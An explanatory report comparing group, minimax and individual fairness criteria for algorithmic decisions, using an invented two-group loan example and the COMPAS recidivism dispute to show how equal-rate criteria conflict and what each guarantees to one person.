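# Group, minimax and individual fairness: how they conflict and what each guarantees to a particular person

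## Decisions, errors and groups: the background

Algorithmic fairness is the study, across computer science, philosophy and law, of when a rule for making decisions about people treats them fairly. Such rules determine, or help an official decide, who gets a loan or a job and which defendants wait for trial in jail. Most of them rely on a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can know this in advance, so some of the decisions will be mistakes, and much of the research is about who bears them.

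According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a dispute over COMPAS did more than any other to start the current debate. COMPAS is a commercial tool that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covered defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a score above "low". Defenders of the tool pointed out that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. The two sides had measured different things, and each described its own measure as a kind of fairness.

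Researchers have since proposed dozens of fairness criteria, and this report compares three families of them. Group fairness requires some rate, such as the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups. The versions that compare error rates go back to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Minimax fairness, introduced in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020), requires the decision rule that serves the worst-served group as well as possible. Individual fairness requires people who are similar for the task to have similar chances of each decision, and comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011).

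### Scores and thresholds

A decision rule maps what the decision-maker knows about a person to a decision. It often has two stages. The first turns the person's details into a score, usually an estimate of how likely the outcome is. The second compares the score with a threshold. A lender, for example, might lend to everybody above the threshold and refuse everybody else. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the best possible score as a kind of lookup table. For each combination of facts about a person, the table holds the share of people with those facts who turn out to have the outcome.

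We will use a small invented example throughout. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. The lender sees each applicant's group and type of credit file. A file can be strong, weak or "thin", meaning it has too little history to be clearly strong or weak.

| File | Applicants in A | Chance of repaying in A | Applicants in B | Chance of repaying in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.9 |
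| Thin | 30 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Weak | 20 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 |

Strong and weak files are equally informative in both groups, but a thin file goes with a good risk in A and a poor one in B. Real data can have this pattern. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a majority population that hires tutors for a college admission test, takes it several times and reports only the best score, while the minority does none of this. The same score would then predict different college performance in the two populations.

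Here, a "chance of 0.9" is a frequency, meaning that nine of every ten applicants with strong files repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against reading such a number as a fact about one applicant. An applicant in group B with a thin file, for example, belongs to three sets with different repayment rates: 30% among the 40 people in B with thin files, 51% (36 of 70) among people with thin files in either group, and 34% among all 100 applicants in B. The arithmetic gives no reason to treat any one of these percentages as the applicant's own. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), argues that writers on fairness tend to move from a fact about a group to a fact about an individual without noticing. In the running example, "chance" means the frequency in the narrowest set the lender can see, which is defined by file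 and group together.

Suppose an applicant repays with probability *p*. Lending is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing is a mistake with probability *p*. A lender who wants to make as few mistakes as possible therefore sets the threshold at 1/2 and lends whenever *p* is above it.

That answer assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true for a bank. A loss function handles the general case by assigning a cost to each pairing of a decision with an outcome. If a bad loan costs *c* and a missed good loan costs *k*, lending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* and refusing has an expected cost of *pk*, so lending is cheaper when *p* is above *c*/(*c* + *k*). Hardt and colleagues used American credit scores from 2003 and considered a lender who makes money only on people with less than an 18% chance of default. For that lender, a bad loan costs about four and a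 half times (82/18) as much as a missed good one, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The lender would therefore refuse people in group A with thin files, whose chance of repaying is 0.8.

Martinez and colleagues call a group's average loss its risk. They also use losses that measure the error in the score itself, such as the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome. The running example uses the simplest loss, which is 1 for lending to a defaulter or refusing a repayer and 0 otherwise, so a group's average loss is the share of decisions about its members that are wrong.

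### The baseline rule

With the threshold at 1/2 and group membership visible, the most accurate rule is to lend to everyone with a strong file and to people in A with thin files, and to refuse everyone else. This rule is the baseline for comparing all other rules for these 200 people.

A confusion table shows how the lender's decisions perform by sorting each group into four cells, according to decision and outcome. In group A, the lender approves 50 people with strong files, of whom 45 repay, and 30 with thin files, of whom 24 repay. That makes 69 loans to people who repay and 11 to people who default. The lender refuses 20 people, 2 of whom would have repaid. The same calculation gives the table for group B.

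| | A: repays | A: defaults | B: repays | B: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the loan | 69 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Refused | 2 | 18 | 16 | 64 |

If repaying and getting the loan both count as "positive", a loan to a repayer is a true positive and a loan to a defaulter is a false positive. Refusing a repayer is a false negative, and refusing a defaulter is a true negative. Nearly every statistic in the fairness literature is a ratio built from the counts of these four outcomes, and the statistics differ mostly in their denominators.

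| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 71 of 100 = 71% | 34 of 100 = 34% |
| Acceptance rate (share who get the loan) | 80 of 100 = 80% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Error rate | 13 of 100 = 13% | 18 of 100 = 18% |
| True positive rate (share of repayers who get the loan) | 69 of 71 = 97% | 18 of 34 = 53% |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters who get the loan) | 11 of 29 = 38% | 2 of 66 = 3% |

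The two groups have similar error rates but different kinds of error. Of the 13 mistakes in A, 11 are loans to people who don't repay, while 16 of the 18 in B are refusals of people who would have repaid. An applicant who would repay is almost certain to get the loan in A but has roughly an even chance in B. The acceptance rates differ even more. Most of the literature calls equal acceptance rates demographic parity or statistical parity, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, lists demographic parity among the four most widely used group criteria. This report uses the plainer name "positive-rate parity".

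This can all happen without a prejudiced lender. The baseline considers only the chances of repayment. For each kind of file in each group, it makes the decision that is more often right, so no other rule that uses the same information makes fewer mistakes in either group. The remaining errors come from how little information the files contain, and thin files alone account for 12 of B's 18 errors.

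The gaps also don't depend on thin files meaning different things in the two groups. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, de Raaij (2026) describes a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. In one group the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in the other evenly from 1/2 to 1. Any two applicants with the same chance get the same answer, but the bank turns away nine in sixteen of the first group's repayers and five in twelve of the second's, because a larger share of the first group's repayers fall below the cutoff.

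Hiding group membership from the lender is an obvious remedy, but in the running example it would raise total errors from 31 to 47. The lender would face 70 indistinguishable thin files, 51% of them belonging to repayers, so lending to them all would be the most accurate choice by a small margin. With richer data, the remedy may have no effect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that many facts that each correlate only slightly with gender or race can together reveal it with high accuracy, so a model trained without the group label can make essentially the same decisions as before.

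A decision rule can also use a lottery, giving each person a probability of each decision. Dwork and colleagues define decision rules this way. Suppose the lender keeps the baseline but tosses a fair coin for each of the 40 people in B with thin files. On average, 20 of them get loans, of whom 6 repay and 14 default. Group B's true positive rate rises from 53% to 71%, its false positive rate from 3% to 24% and its error rate from 18% to 26%. Each new rate is halfway between the rates from refusing all 40 and accepting all 40. Weighting the coin differently would give any other point between them, so a lottery can achieve a target rate that no fixed threshold reaches.

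### When "positive" is bad news

In lending, the positive decision is the one the applicant wants, but in recidivism prediction a "positive" is a person whom the tool marks as likely to reoffend, and who may be jailed as a result. ProPublica published the full counts for COMPAS, treating every score above "low" as a positive.

| | Black: reoffended | Black: did not | White: reoffended | White: did not |
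|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

The false positives here are the 805 black and 349 white defendants who were predicted to reoffend but did not, and they are the ones with a grievance. In the loan example, the corresponding grievance belongs to the false negatives, the 2 applicants in A and 16 in B who would have repaid but were denied loans. A high false positive rate therefore harms a group of defendants, while for a group of borrowers it means that many people got loans they could not repay, which hurts the lender and may or may not hurt them. People who model loan default also often label default as the positive class, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan identify as a frequent source of confusion. In the running example, "positive" always means repaying or getting the loan.

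Even for a single tool, the meaning of an error depends on the decision that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to choose whom to offer helpful services instead of whom to detain. The surplus of false positives among black defendants would be unchanged, but it would no longer look like an injustice against them.

The choice of denominator also matters in practice. True and false positive rates are calculated only among people who share an outcome, so they need not change when the mix of outcomes changes, but the share of positive predictions that are correct does depend on the mix. (Under the baseline, that share is 69 of 80 loans in A, or 86%, and 18 of 20 in B, or 90%.) An error in ProPublica's dataset shows the difference. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica assembled its data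 had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changed the share of "higher risk" labels that proved right but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's central finding about unequal error rates therefore still holds, though anyone who takes base rates from the data should use the corrected version.

With real data, the outcome columns are hard to fill in. Chouldechova and Roth note that one learns whether a prisoner would reoffend only by releasing that prisoner, and a bank likewise can't observe whether the people it turns down would have repaid. They add that the records show arrests rather than crimes, and there is reason to think that arrests, especially for drug offences, fall more heavily on minorities whom the police watch more closely. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a warning that a student may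 drop out leads to help that keeps the student enrolled. The loan example avoids these problems by assuming that each of its 200 applicants would repay or default as the tables show, whether or not they get the loan.

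## What it takes to guarantee something to one person

Under the baseline rule, the lender refuses 12 people in group B who have thin files and would have repaid. Each of them has at least three true complaints. The first is that they would have repaid, the second is that someone in group A with the same type of file got a loan, and the third is that 53% of B's repayers get loans, against 97% of A's. The lender could remove the second and third complaints without lending that person anything. Refusing the people in A with thin files would remove the second, and refusing still more people in A would remove the third by equalising the rates.

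To find out what a fairness criterion offers a particular person, we have to ask whether its guarantee covers each person or only an average, whether it concerns the person's chances or the decision itself, whether it depends on how other people fare, and whether the person could show that someone had broken it.

### Averages and persons

Suppose the lender reaches positive-rate parity by keeping the 20 loans in B and cutting A's loans to 20, all for people with strong files. The acceptance rate is now 20% in both groups, whichever 20 of the 50 people in A with strong files get the loans. The other 30 have the same files and the same chance of repaying, but they can't claim that their rejection violates parity.

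Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, trace this weakness to the word "rate", which normally means an average over people. They propose averaging instead over many decisions about the same person, such as those on a pupil's applications to different schools. A person's error rate is then the chance that a randomly drawn decision about them is wrong. A system meets their standard, for chosen values of α and β, if for some number γ at most a share β of people have error rates more than α away from γ. For example, with γ = 0.1, α = 0.02 and β = 0.01, at least 99% of people would have an error rate between 8% and 12%.

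That comes much closer to guaranteeing something to one person, though the remaining 1% could fare far worse. The standard also sets no upper limit on γ. Tossing a coin for every decision would give everyone an error rate of 1/2 and meet the standard perfectly, so Kearns and colleagues look for the most accurate system that meets it. Each person's error rate is also an average over many decisions, and someone who applies for one mortgage in a lifetime has only one decision to count.

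### Chances and decisions

An *ex ante* promise is about a person's chances before a lottery, while an *ex post* promise is about the decision the person gets. With the coin toss for B's thin files, all 40 applicants have the same chance ex ante. Ex post, about half of them have loans, and nothing in the files explains the difference between them and the rest.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) describes the same gap for two equally promising candidates for one job. The gap narrows if the two compete many times, with a new toss each time, because each then wins about half. An online shop that ranks the same products repeatedly can therefore come close to fairness in both senses, but an employer with one post to fill can't. Singh and colleagues still think the employer should consider tossing a coin. In their view, choosing an applicant with a grade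 average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to random, though it is easier to defend.

A lottery can't strengthen an ex post promise that must hold for every result the lottery might produce. If every possible result keeps the promise, the decision-maker could choose one in advance and skip the draw. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves a version of this for goods that must be handed out one at a time as they arrive.

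Measures of how the worst-off person fares also depend on whether they are applied before or after a random choice is made. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to locate a shared facility, distinguishes the largest expected cost to anyone, max E[*c*], from the expected value of the largest cost, E[max *c*]. If a coin flip decides which of two people bears a cost of 1, the largest expected cost is 1/2, but the expected largest cost is 1 because one of them always bears that cost.

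### Treated worse, or treated wrongly

Philosophers call a claim comparative if it depends on what others get or are due, and non-comparative if it doesn't. "I would have repaid" is non-comparative because it refers to nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. If several people have a claim to the pie, John's fair slice depends on the others. If somebody has promised John the whole pie, he is due all of it, even if others are hungry.

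The two kinds of justice can conflict. The encyclopedia gives the example of several candidates who deserve an academic honour about equally, when there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some is unjust to the rest by comparison. Honouring none removes that inequality but leaves every candidate with less than they deserve.

For the person complaining, the main practical difference is the remedy. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a law review essay, gives the example of a judge who may choose any sentence from five to ten years and gives one offender five and another ten for an identical part in the same crime. Giving both offenders five years would cure the inequality, and so would giving both ten. But if the law entitles an offender to five years and the judge imposes seven, only a five-year sentence would correct the wrong. The essay notes exceptions to this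 contrast. Unequal pay, for example, is a comparative wrong, yet an employer who breaks the US Equal Pay Act must raise the lower wage.

Complaints about group rates are comparative too, but it is less clear who is entitled to make them. Robert Long explores this in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* (2020), with the example of a teacher who marks papers for two sections of a course. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and in each section, one in five of the teacher's Bs should have been an A. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, of which 2 get a B (10%). Section 2 has 10, of which 4 get a B (40%). Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

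Long accepts that Filbert can complain about his grade, but not that his section affected it. The teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. The refused applicant in B differs because the lender would have approved the same thin file in A. But that is the complaint about another person's file, and it would stand even if the two groups had equal rates.

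Minimax fairness is neither comparative nor non-comparative in these senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the same of John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Applying that principle means comparing possible institutions rather than people, and applying minimax fairness likewise means comparing possible decision rules.

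### Finite evidence

In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea of showing a breach. They begin with a student who is upset about being rejected by a university and later graduates with distinction from a similar one. The degree suggests that the first university made a mistake. The student has a much stronger case that the rejection was unfair if they can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

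In this framework, a fairness notion takes a population and a decision rule and returns a verdict of "fair" or "unfair". It must satisfy two conditions. If everyone in the population has identical features, there is nobody to compare, so the verdict must be "fair". Two rules that make the same decisions about everyone in the population must also get the same verdict. The first condition excludes accuracy, which can be checked one person at a time.

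A fairness notion has the *k-finite evidence property* if, for every unfair rule, there is a set of at most *k* people that proves the rule unfair. As long as those people are present and their decisions stay the same, the rule must still count as unfair, no matter who else joins or leaves or what the rule decides about them. Showing unfairness requires a comparison, so *k* is at least 2. Ben-David and colleagues propose this property as the dividing line between individual and group fairness.

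Two people are enough to prove a breach of similarity-based fairness, the version of individual fairness that Dwork and colleagues introduced, if their chances differ by more than the Lipschitz condition allows for the distance between them. Two are also enough for meritocratic fairness, which forbids preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Ben-David and colleagues add a "convexity" requirement. If a lender looks only at income, lends to people earning $30,000 and $50,000, and refuses somebody earning $40,000, those three people prove a breach of convexity. If the lender considers *d* features, proving such a breach never takes more than *d* + 2 people.

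Group criteria don't have the property, because adding or removing people can change the verdict. Given any set of applicants offered as evidence against positive-rate parity, we can add, for each one, another applicant from the same group who gets the opposite decision. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of exactly 50%, so parity holds. The same method works for equalised odds if each added applicant also matches the original on whether they repay, since every true and false positive rate then becomes 50%. Even the full list of 200 applicants in the running example isn't finite evidence in this sense, because adding another 200 could change the groups' acceptance rates from 80% and 20% to 50% each.

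The table gives the classification from Ben-David and colleagues. Pairwise fairness is a variant of similarity-based fairness in which human judges list the pairs of people they consider similar.

| Criterion | People needed as evidence | Depends on actual outcomes? | Shows who is mistreated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based fairness | 2 | No | No |
| Pairwise fairness | 2 | No | No |
| Meritocratic fairness | 2 | Yes | Yes |
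| Convexity requirement | Up to *d* + 2 | No | Yes |
| Positive-rate parity | No finite set | No | No |
| Equalised odds | No finite set | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | No finite set | Yes | Yes |

The last column reflects a further postulate, that a meaningful notion of individual fairness must identify the mistreated people in every evidence set, just as a plaintiff in court has to show that they were harmed themselves. The original form of similarity-based fairness fails this test because it shows only that two people were treated too differently, not which of them was mistreated. Ranking the decisions solves this problem. If a loan counts as better than a refusal, the person the lender refused is the one with the grievance.

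The entry for meritocratic fairness holds only under certain conditions. Suppose "more qualified" means "more likely to repay", and the lender estimates that likelihood from everyone with the same file. New applicants could then change which of two people counts as more qualified, so looking at those two alone would no longer show whether the guarantee was broken. Looking at the two is enough if the ranking doesn't depend on the population, or if it is based on whether they actually repaid.

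Evidence sets can also be used to measure how exposed each person is to mistreatment. Suppose that any two people with thin files count as similar, whatever their group. Each of the 40 people in B with thin files can then point to any of the 30 people in A with thin files. A randomly chosen applicant has a 15% chance of being one of those 30, and ten random draws include at least one of them about 80% of the time. In this example, 40% of group B and nobody in group A has such a complaint. Ben-David and colleagues suggest comparing groups by such figures. Unlike equalised odds, these figures can be traced back to the particular people who have a complaint.

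### Proof and protection

A rule may treat people badly even when nobody has evidence against it. Ben-David and colleagues consider a rule that accepts only one of *m* similar people. Each of the other *m* − 1 can cite that person's acceptance as evidence of unfairness, so a score based on the share of people with a complaint is (*m* − 1)/*m*, close to the worst possible. But a score based on the share of decisions that would have to change to remove all complaints is at most 1/*m*, close to the best possible, because refusing the accepted person too would leave nobody with a complaint.

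If the lender had accepted just one of the 40 people in B with thin files, withdrawing that loan would end 39 complaints within the group but help nobody. The original rule was better for one person and no worse for anyone else, a relation economists call Pareto dominance, and the change is a case of levelling down. After the change, all 12 people who would have repaid go without a loan, and none of them can object that someone else in B with a thin file got one.

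Group criteria permit something similar. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) discusses rules that equalise error rates by making some decisions about the better-served group at random. This harms that group without helping the worse-served one. The people who get random decisions may be picked by chance, not because they are the hardest to judge.

Evidence can also exist but be unavailable to the person who needs it, since applicants rarely see each other's files. When a rule uses lotteries, similarity-based fairness concerns probabilities, but applicants see only decisions. If two people with identical files get different answers, the lender may have tossed a fair coin or favoured one of them. The two-person proof therefore works only for someone who can find out both people's probabilities. Singh and colleagues note that statistical tests can keep a decision-maker honest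 over many draws, but that verifying that a lottery took place is much harder, or even impossible, in a one-off decision.

On the other hand, people can prove a group disparity from the records of real cases, even though adding imaginary ones could change the rates. ProPublica did so with thousands of court records. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), which is about checking software for fairness, describes checking group fairness as calculating a few probabilities. If the program fails, though, it may be hard to explain clearly why it accepts 40% of a minority and 70% of the majority, because the explanation could involve an enormous number of cases. Individual fairness is notoriously hard to prove for a whole program, but a single pair of people can disprove it. So a regulator with all the records can more easily enforce equal rates, while individual fairness is more useful to somebody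 who has one good comparison.

### The lone applicant

If fairness is always comparative, a bank's only applicant can be misjudged but never treated unfairly. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness supports this view. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome thinks a person's claim to a good demands both that somebody satisfy it and that equal claims get equal treatment, but only the second demand is a matter of fairness. Giving the good to nobody is therefore perfectly fair, even when it is clearly wrong. A lottery is less fair, because it gives people equal chances but unequal outcomes. On this view, refusing all 40 people with thin files can be fair and still be a bad decision.

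*Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* similarly argues that even the claim to be judged as an individual is comparative, because the complaint is that a person is treated as equal to everyone else in the same racial category.

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, disagree with Broome. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. He could pay them 10 and 30, which is half of what he owes each, or 5 and 15, which is a quarter. For Broome the two divisions are equally fair. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness also requires Romeo to pay as much of what he owes as he can, because Abram's claim to 20 doesn't depend on what anyone else is due. They call such claims absolute and give them priority over proportional treatment. If Abram were the only creditor and Romeo kept the money, that would be unfair to Abram under their theory,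 but wrong for some other reason under Broome's.

A non-comparative criterion can be as exact as a comparative one. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) judges each decision by how far it departs from the one an auditor's own rule would give. If the departure is always less than ε, and the auditor's rule treats any two similar people within δ of each other, then the decision-maker treats those two people within 2ε + δ of each other. For example, if the lender's chances of approval are always within 10 percentage points of the auditor's, and the auditor keeps similar people within 5 points, the lender keeps them within 25. The reverse doesn't hold, since a lender who refuses everyone treats similar people identically but may be far from what any sensible auditor would do. The value of the guarantee depends on the quality of the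 auditor's rule.

Taken strictly, Ben-David and colleagues' first postulate, that fairness is comparative, also implies that minimax fairness isn't a fairness notion. In a population with one group and one kind of file, where 90% of people would repay, a lender who refuses everyone is wrong 90% of the time. Lending to everyone would reduce that to 10%, so the refusal rule fails the minimax criterion. Ben-David and colleagues would still have to call the rule fair, because there is nobody to compare.

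The strength of the lone applicant's complaint depends largely on what the decision-maker owes them. Filbert's paper deserves an A whatever his classmates wrote. Defendants arguably have a right against needless detention, as Long says, and that right doesn't depend on how many others are in jail. It is harder to argue that a bank owes a loan to everyone who would repay, because it can't tell who they are. It might owe each applicant a competent judgement based on the information it has. Under the baseline rule, the lender gives such a judgement to all 40 people in B with thin files, and still refuses the 12 of them who would have repaid.

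## Equal rates across groups

Group fairness requires the lender to close a gap between groups A and B, such as a difference in how likely applicants who would repay are to get a loan. The four best-known criteria differ on which gap to close.

### Four kinds of equality

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means that a person gets the loan and *Y* = 1 that they would repay. *G* is their group and *S* their score. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is then the share of group A that gets the loan. Positive-rate parity requires

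P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

Parity has the advantage, as Dwork and colleagues point out, that knowing someone got the loan gives no clue to their group. A lender also can't evade parity by using postcode as a stand-in for race, because parity applies to results, not inputs. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The "80% rule" of American discrimination law is a looser version, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. The baseline rule fails this test because B's rate is a quarter of A's.

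The trouble with parity, according to Hardt and colleagues, is that it forbids perfect decisions. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would lend to 71 people in A and 34 in B, and would violate parity without making a single mistake. Their alternatives compare only people who share an outcome. Equal opportunity requires that repayers have the same chance of a loan in both groups:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B).

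Equalised odds requires this and the same equation for defaulters, with *Y* = 0. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both criteria. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that such conditions are appealing because, if two people in different groups go on to behave the same way, neither has done anything to deserve a worse assessment than the other.

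Calibration within groups applies to the score and not to the decision. For every score *s* that the lender gives out, it requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*.

If scores are not calibrated, a lender has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups. In the running example, scores based on both file and group are calibrated, but scores based on the file alone would not be, because they would give thin files the same 0.51 in both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found the same fault in COMPAS with respect to gender. Women with a score of seven out of ten reoffended less than half the time, while men with that score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. Wisconsin avoids the problem by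 using separate risk tools for men and women.

Calibration barely constrains a lender who cares only about accuracy. Hardt and colleagues observe that under the most accurate possible score, people with the same score are always equally likely to repay, whatever their group. They see this as a sign that the score makes full use of group membership, not that it protects anyone from discrimination.

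### From one score to equal rates

Hardt and colleagues also worked out how to turn an existing score into decisions that satisfy equalised odds. Their method is a form of post-processing, meaning it leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only how the decision-maker uses its output.

It starts with an ROC curve for each group, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the lender lowers the threshold. The running example has only three kinds of file, so each curve has four corners.

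| Who gets a loan | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong files | 17% | 63% | 3% | 53% |
| Strong and thin files | 38% | 97% | 45% | 88% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Straight lines join the corners because choosing at random between two neighbouring thresholds gives rates on the line between them. The lender can also reach points below the curve by ignoring some of the information in the files, but can't reach points above it.

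Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie on or below both curves. The curves cross at a false positive rate of 19% and a true positive rate of 66%. The best candidates are on whichever curve is lower, which is A's up to the crossing and B's after it.

No other shared point has fewer errors than the crossing. Raising both groups' false positive rates by one percentage point adds 0.95 bad loans, since there are 95 defaulters in all. To the left of the crossing, this also raises the shared true positive rate by at least 1.63 points, which adds at least 1.7 good loans among the 105 repayers, so total errors fall. To the right, the true positive rate rises by at most 0.83 points, which adds at most 0.87 good loans, so total errors rise.

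To equalise the rates, the lender must decide thin files by lottery, approving each with a probability of 8% in A and 38% in B. It approves every strong file and refuses every weak one. The error rate is then 29.5% in A and 24% in B. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best available estimate, no rule that satisfies equalised odds does better than the best rule obtained this way. If the score is close to the best estimate, the resulting rule is close to optimal.

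Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because the two points need only have the same height. In the most accurate solution, the lender gives loans to everyone with a thin file in B and to 74% of people with thin files in A, so that 88% of repayers in each group get loans. If the score were finely graded, the lender could equalize these rates using one fixed threshold for each group and no lottery.

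Under positive-rate parity, raising the shared acceptance rate by one point adds one loan in each group. Above 20%, B has no strong files left, so each extra loan there goes to someone with a thin file and adds 0.4 errors on average (0.7 − 0.3). The extra loan in A removes 0.8 errors if it goes to someone with a strong file and 0.6 if it goes to someone with a thin one. Raising the rate therefore reduces total errors until B's thin files run out at 60%. After that, each extra loan in B goes to someone with a weak file and adds 0.8 errors, more than the extra loan in A removes. The most accurate parity rule therefore accepts 60% of each group, including a third of A's thin files and all of B's.

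| Rule | Thin files accepted (A / B) | Acceptance rate (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Error rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% | 97% / 53% | 38% / 3% | 13% / 18% |
| Equal opportunity | 74% / 100% | 72% / 60% | 88% / 88% | 32% / 45% | 18% / 34% |
| Equalised odds | 8% / 38% | 52% / 35% | 66% / 66% | 19% / 19% | 29.5% / 24% |
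| Positive-rate parity | 33% / 100% | 60% / 60% | 75% / 88% | 24% / 45% | 25% / 34% |

All three criteria give B's repayers a better chance of a loan but raise B's error rate. Most people in B with thin files would default, so to reach the 12 who would repay, the lender must lend to many who wouldn't. Equalised odds also achieves part of its equality by levelling down. It denies loans to about 22 of the 24 people in A with thin files who would repay, and because the lender isn't short of money, these refusals don't get anybody in B a loan.

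Hardt and colleagues used credit scores from a sample of about 300,000 Americans to compare a lender's profit under each rule with the most it could earn by setting the best threshold for each racial group. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and positive-rate parity 69.8%. Under the single threshold, black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other borrowers who would not default, while the reverse was true under positive-rate parity.

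Hardt and colleagues see the lender's cost as partly an advantage. An unconstrained lender can neglect a small group whose repayment is hard to predict from their files, and the creditworthy people in that group suffer as a result. Under equalised odds the lender has to classify everybody as poorly as the group it classifies worst, so it loses money until it finds better information about that group. In the running example, records of rent payments might separate the 12 people in B who would repay from the 28 who wouldn't.

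A lender can also require the groups' rates to be only approximately equal. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose minimising a weighted sum of errors while letting the groups' false negative rates differ by a small tolerance. If the lender in the example allowed approval rates for the groups' repayers to differ by five percentage points, total errors would fall from about 52 under exact equal opportunity to 49.

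### COMPAS and the impossibility results

In these terms, ProPublica objected that COMPAS violated equalised odds, and the tool's defenders replied that it was calibrated. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, also showed that a "high risk" label was about equally likely to be correct for black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at scores above four instead of above seven, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates between the two groups at either cutoff.

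Chouldechova then showed that the gaps were unavoidable. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group has TPR × *pN* true positives and FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* false positives. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive decisions that are correct. By definition, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Putting these together gives

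FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For group A under the baseline, this is 71/29 × 11/69 × 69/71 = 11/29, or 38%, as before.

Now suppose that two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate. The last two factors are then equal, and the false positive rates differ exactly as much as *p*/(1 − *p*) does. So if the base rates differ, a rule can't equalise PPV and both error rates, unless it makes no false positives at all. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which makes *p*/(1 − *p*) about 1.06 for one group and 0.65 for the other. Even with everything else equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.6 times as high. (The data error described earlier exaggerates reoffending, but the argument requires only that the base rates differ.)

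In the running example, 86% of the baseline's loans in group A and 90% of those in group B go to people who repay. The equalised-odds rule makes the error rates match but widens the gap between these shares, which become 90% and 64%.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. In place of error rates they use average scores. "Balance for the positive class" means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and "balance for the negative class" means the same for people who don't. Their theorem follows from the identity above if we apply it to one score at a time, counting everyone with score *s* as a positive. By calibration, the PPV of that label is *s* itself, so

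P(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 0) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × P(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 1).

Multiply both sides by *s* and add up over all the scores. The left side becomes the average score of the defaulters, *x*. On the right, the sum is the average of 1 − *s* among the repayers, which is 1 minus their average score *y*. The result is

*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

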